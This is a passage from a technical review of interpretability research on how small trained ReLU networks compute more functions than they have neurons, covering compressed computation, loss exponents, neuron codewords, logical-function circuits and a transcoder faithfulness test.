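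## Later trained networks and what they tested

The theory shows that a layer can compute more functions than it has neurons if someone chooses its weights well. It doesn't show whether gradient descent finds such weights, a question that a new toy network seemed to answer. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) trained 50 hidden neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. This task is easier to score than the absolute value because one neuron computes one ReLU exactly, so a network that doesn't share neurons can compute the ReLU of exactly 50 inputs.

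### The compressed computation model

Braun and colleagues were developing a method that splits a trained network's weights into separate mechanisms, and they wanted to test it on mechanisms that shared neurons. In their compressed computation model, a fixed random matrix gives each input its own direction in a 1,000-dimensional space. The neurons read from this space and add their results to it, and the transpose of the same matrix maps the result to the outputs. The original vector also passes straight through to the output, as in a language model, so the target is xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) and the neurons only have to compute ReLU(xᵢ).

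Ignoring an input gives an average squared error of 1/6 when that input is nonzero, since ReLU(x)² averages 1/3 for positive values and is zero for negative ones. A "naive" network that gives the correct output for 50 inputs and ignores the other 50 has a loss of 1/12, or 0.083, per active feature. The trained network's loss was about 0.06. It also handled all 100 inputs in much the same way. When one input was 1 and the rest were zero, the output for that input was about 1.6 instead of 2.

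Even so, Braun and colleagues suspected that the solution depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should, and they called it "compressed computation" to distinguish the two.

### A side effect of the labels

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the low loss to an accident in the set-up. (They first presented the work at a workshop in 2025.) The directions of any two inputs are nearly but not exactly perpendicular, so the direct path carries a little of each input into every other output. The labels contain no such leakage, which means that the neurons have to cancel it as well as compute the ReLUs. Their real target is

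ReLU(x) + Mx,

where Mᵢⱼ, for two different inputs, is minus the dot product of their directions. Its typical size is 1/√1000, or about 0.03.

Bhagat and colleagues trained a simpler network directly on this target so that they could vary M freely. Random mixing matrices reproduced the effect, and a symmetric random matrix gave almost the same losses as the original embedding. As they made M smaller, the advantage over the naive network shrank, and they found none when M was zero.

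It was still possible that mixing only helped training reach a good solution, which would then work without mixing. To test this, they took a network trained with mixing and continued training it on clean labels. The loss immediately rose to the naive level or above.

A rough calculation, which does not come from the paper, shows how an extra task can lower the loss. Suppose one input is active and positive. The neurons then have to reproduce one column of the matrix I + M, where I is the identity, and 50 neurons can cover only 50 of its 100 dimensions. If M is zero, every dimension matters equally, so half of the squared error remains whichever 50 the network covers. A symmetric random M stretches some directions and shrinks others, so the network can cover the stretched ones and leave out the shrunken ones, which add less error. If the neurons stay off for negative inputs, this gives a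 loss of about 0.063, close to the observed value.

This fits another of their findings, that the neurons' weights lie mostly in the space of the 50 largest singular vectors of the mixing matrix. The trained solution is still not fully understood. A network they built from M alone beat the naive loss, but its weights looked different from the trained network's, and it did not match that network's loss.

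Bhagat and colleagues also explained the puzzle about sparsity. Braun and colleagues had tested each network only at the sparsity used to train it. Bhagat and colleagues tested networks across a range of sparsities and found two solutions. Networks trained with p below about 0.05 spread their neurons over all the inputs. Those trained with p above about 0.2 mostly gave half the inputs one neuron each and approximated the rest with a constant.

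### Changing the exponent

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the direct path and the embedding, which left 50 neurons without biases, a linear output and the plain target ReLU(x). Each input was nonzero 2% of the time. When they trained this network on squared error, it computed ReLU for half the inputs and ignored the others, as Bhagat and colleagues had found. When they trained it on the fourth power of the error, which was Lucius Bushnaq's idea, it computed all 100 functions about equally well.

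Evenness is measured here as the standard deviation of the 100 features' errors divided by their mean. A network that computes half the features perfectly and has equal errors on the rest scores 1. Training on squared error gave 0.999, while exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8 all gave between 0.028 and 0.046. So the exponent doesn't have to be four for the errors to be even, as long as it is above two.

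The reason is that a higher exponent makes a few large errors much more expensive than many small ones. Suppose one input is 1 and the rest are zero. The naive network makes an error of 1 in half of these cases and none in the others, so its average total is 0.5 under either exponent. The sharing network outputs about 0.81 instead of 1 for the active feature, and interference makes the other 99 outputs slightly wrong, by about 0.08 each. (The 0.08 is an estimate from the reported structure of the network and does not appear in the paper.) The two totals for the sharing network are then

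squared error: 0.19² + 99 × 0.08² ≈ 0.67

fourth power: 0.19⁴ + 99 × 0.08⁴ ≈ 0.005.

By this estimate, sharing is somewhat worse than the naive solution under squared error but about a hundred times better under the fourth power. The measured advantage is smaller, about 28 times, presumably because interference adds up when two or more features are active, as they are in about 60% of the training inputs. The low output of 0.81 is part of the same trade-off, since scaling down every output also scales down the interference.

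The result therefore doesn't contradict Bhagat and colleagues. The network shares neurons because the loss function rewards it, and whether that loss function is realistic depends on whether later layers can tolerate many small errors better than a few large ones.

### How the sharing network works

Each feature has a codeword, a set of 5 to 7 neurons that respond strongly to it. Each neuron belongs to the codewords of 10 to 12 features. An input's weights to its codeword neurons average 0.34, and its weights to the other neurons average −0.02. When only one input is active and it is positive, its codeword neurons turn on and the others stay off. When it is negative, its codeword neurons stay off and the others barely respond, so the output is close to zero, which is the ReLU of a negative input.

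The output weights roughly undo the input weights. They are close to a scaled pseudoinverse, the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that is not square. Because any two codewords share few neurons, the active feature's own output receives much more input than the other outputs do.

In one of several tests of this account, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activations that one feature produces on its codeword and moved them to another feature's codeword. In every pair of features with codewords of equal length, the second feature's output became the largest. Which neurons are active, rather than their exact activations, therefore determines which feature has the largest output.

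They also replaced all the weights with values set by three numbers: one input weight for neurons in the codeword, one for neurons outside it, and a scale for the output weights. With the trained network's codewords, this simplified network had 1.13 times the trained network's loss. The naive network had about 28 times the trained network's loss, and adding a constant to its ignored outputs only reduced this to about 26 times.

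The particular codewords hardly matter as long as they overlap little. Codewords that the researchers designed, with five neurons per feature and little overlap, gave 1.12 times the trained network's loss. Random codewords of the same length, with no attempt to reduce overlap, gave 1.90 times. The remaining gap comes from small variations in the weights, which the researchers only partly understand. Neurons that serve more features tend to have smaller weights, but this accounts for only about two-thirds of the variation.

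A larger version with 1,000 features and 500 neurons also spread its errors evenly. They did not check whether it used the same mechanism.

### Was the 2022 network already an example?

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim write that, until very recently, no toy model had arrived at computation in superposition through training rather than by design. Yet Elhage and colleagues had trained the absolute-value network four years earlier and presented it as exactly that. The two experiments differ in several ways that matter here:

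| | Absolute-value network (2022) | Fourth-power network (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and hidden neurons | 100 and 40 | 100 and 50 |
| Functions it could compute exactly without sharing | 20 | 50 |
| Output | A ReLU and a bias for each feature | Linear, with no bias |
| Importance of features | Falls by 20% from each feature to the next | Equal |
| Training loss | Squared error | Fourth power of the error |
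| Comparison with a network that doesn't share | None reported | About 28 times the trained loss |
| Error on each feature | Not reported | Nearly equal for all 100 |

The 2022 network meets the broad definition of computation in superposition, but the published results don't show whether it meets the strict one. It cannot meet the strict definition if its output ReLUs count as neurons, because it then has more neurons than functions to compute.

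The 2026 network meets the strict definition because it computes 100 functions with 50 neurons and no other nonlinearity. Its readout is also linear, as Hänni and colleagues require. However, an input of 1 gives an output of about 0.81, so the network fails their accuracy standard for any tolerance below about 0.19.

The output ReLUs probably also explain why sharing helped under squared error in 2022 but not in 2026. In the five-feature storage example, a shared representation had the higher squared error until a ReLU removed the negative interference, which a linear output cannot do. Training the 2026 network on squared error with ReLUs at the output would test this directly.

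In *Compressed Computation*, Adam Newgas reserves "computation in superposition" for networks whose inputs already overlap, and uses "compressed computation" for those that merely have too few neurons. He considers the computation in "Toy Models of Superposition" largely trivial. By his definition, both networks in the table perform compressed computation, because each of their inputs has its own coordinate. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained a version with Braun and colleagues' embedding and got the same solution, but the inputs in that embedding overlap very little because there are only 100 of them in 1,000 dimensions. When they reduced the embedding to 50 dimensions, the errors were still fairly even, with a score of 0.20 rather than 0.03.

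Borobia and colleagues describe the debate as one about which kind of readout a trained network maintains. That is part of the debate, but the experiments also differ in how they score errors, and the choice of score alone determines whether the 50-neuron network shares.

### Networks trained on logical functions

Newgas's own experiment, from July 2025, counts against the claim that there were no earlier trained examples. He trained 1,000 neurons on Universal AND with 100 inputs, three of them active at a time. That makes 4,950 ANDs, each with a linear readout, or almost five for every neuron. He gave equal total weight in the loss to pairs with neither, one or both inputs active, so that the many zeros wouldn't outweigh the rare positive cases.

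In the resulting circuit, each neuron's input weights take only two values, typically about 0.1 and −0.25. For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups: those with the positive weight for both inputs, those with the negative weight for both, and two groups with one of each. As with Hänni and colleagues' random weights, the readout adds the matching groups and subtracts the mixed ones. With a bias of 0.05, for example, the group averages are as follows, ignoring all other inputs:

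| Active inputs | Both weights positive | Both negative | Mixed groups | Sum × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 and 0.05 | 0 |
| One | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 and 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 |

Every neuron in this dense circuit contributes to every AND, unlike in the sparse construction of Hänni and colleagues. This increases the interference in each neuron but gives the readout many more neurons to average over. Newgas estimates that the dense circuit is more accurate in wide layers when few inputs are active. Training did not separate the ANDs into their own neurons, even when there were enough neurons to do so.

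However, the hidden layer may have needed little training. When Newgas froze the layer's weights at random values and trained only the readout, the readout followed a similar pattern. The two-valued weights reduced the loss only by a constant factor. The experiment shows that ordinary training can use shared neurons, but is weaker evidence that training organises them.

In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained networks on an easier task. Each network had a single output, which had to be on if at least one AND in a list was true. In one example, 16 neurons had to handle eight ANDs of two inputs each. The two inputs to each AND acquired positive weights to the same set of neurons, and the sets for different ANDs overlapped. One neuron served four ANDs, although there were enough neurons for every AND to have two of its own.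 Adler and colleagues suggest that gradient descent finds overlapping solutions because there are far more of them than separate ones.

Adler and colleagues then tested longer lists of ANDs, each with four inputs. Errors began to appear when the number of ANDs reached roughly the number of neurons, which a simple count explains. About half the neurons count towards a "yes", and about half of their input weights are positive. Each AND needs four positive weights on the same neuron, so a network with m neurons, n inputs and K ANDs has room for about mn/(16K) neurons per AND. With 32 neurons, 32 inputs and 32 ANDs, that is two neurons per AND, which is about where accuracy began to fall. They conclude that these networks don't really achieve superposition in the strict sense, even though their neurons are polysemantic.

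The recent example Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim refer to is Gibson's *Neural networks learn bloom filters* (2026). Gibson trained a small ReLU network to identify which few items from a large vocabulary were present in a weighted sum. The network had to give those items equal probability, whatever their weights. The trained network assigned each item a sparse set of neurons, much like the codewords above.

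The solution resembles a Bloom filter, a data structure that records a set by marking several positions for each member. An item passes the membership test if all its positions are marked. Members always pass, but a non-member occasionally passes too, because other items happen to have marked all its positions. Gibson's network is similarly right nearly always but occasionally includes an extra item. The designs of Hänni and colleagues, by contrast, keep the error small on every permitted input. Gibson's explanation of the network is incomplete and does not account for how evenly it divides the probability.

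### Absolute value as a test with a known answer

Braun and colleagues built their model to test an interpretability method, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to use theirs the same way now that they know how it works. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) used the absolute value to test transcoders, which researchers train to imitate a layer of a network with units that are rarely active and therefore easier to interpret. A transcoder can match a layer's outputs without computing them in the same way. Whether it does is easy to check for the absolute value, because the correct circuit is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for each input.

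On ordinary sparse data, the transcoders recovered this circuit almost exactly. Olah then made one data point appear repeatedly, in 5% of the data in his main example. This point, u, has a 1 in its first three coordinates and zeros elsewhere. The transcoder now learned an extra unit that adds

u ReLU(λ u·x − b)

to the output, where λ and b are constants. With λ = 1 and b = 2, for instance, the unit is off when only one or two of the three inputs are 1. When all three are 1, it outputs exactly the right answer.

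The original function has no unit that memorises this point. The transcoder learned one because training penalises active units, and the memorising unit replaces the three active units that the correct circuit needs for this point. Olah found that memorisation depends on the product of the point's frequency and the penalty's strength.

The outputs at u are the same either way, but they respond differently to small changes in the inputs. If the first input falls from 1 to 0.9, only the first absolute value should change, but in the numerical example above, all three outputs would fall to 0.9. The Jacobian, the matrix of each output's slope with respect to each input, captures this difference. Olah therefore added a penalty for any difference between the transcoder's Jacobian and that of the original function. Comparing the full matrices would take a lot of computation, so he compared their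 effects on random vectors. The memorising unit disappeared, although the units for the three inputs involved remained slightly distorted.

Olah presents this as a preliminary result and points out two difficulties. First, a transcoder can cheat by learning units with large weights but very negative biases. These units are barely active, so they incur little penalty, but they still change the slopes. Second, a perfect match may be the wrong goal if the original network uses superposition. When a feature is spread over ten neurons that also serve other features, the Jacobian should contain one large component for that feature and nine small ones that are only side effects of sharing. A transcoder that matched all ten would also copy the interference.

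Olah's test avoids this second problem because the exact absolute-value function involves no sharing. He deferred the question of how a network computes absolute values in superposition when it has too few neurons.
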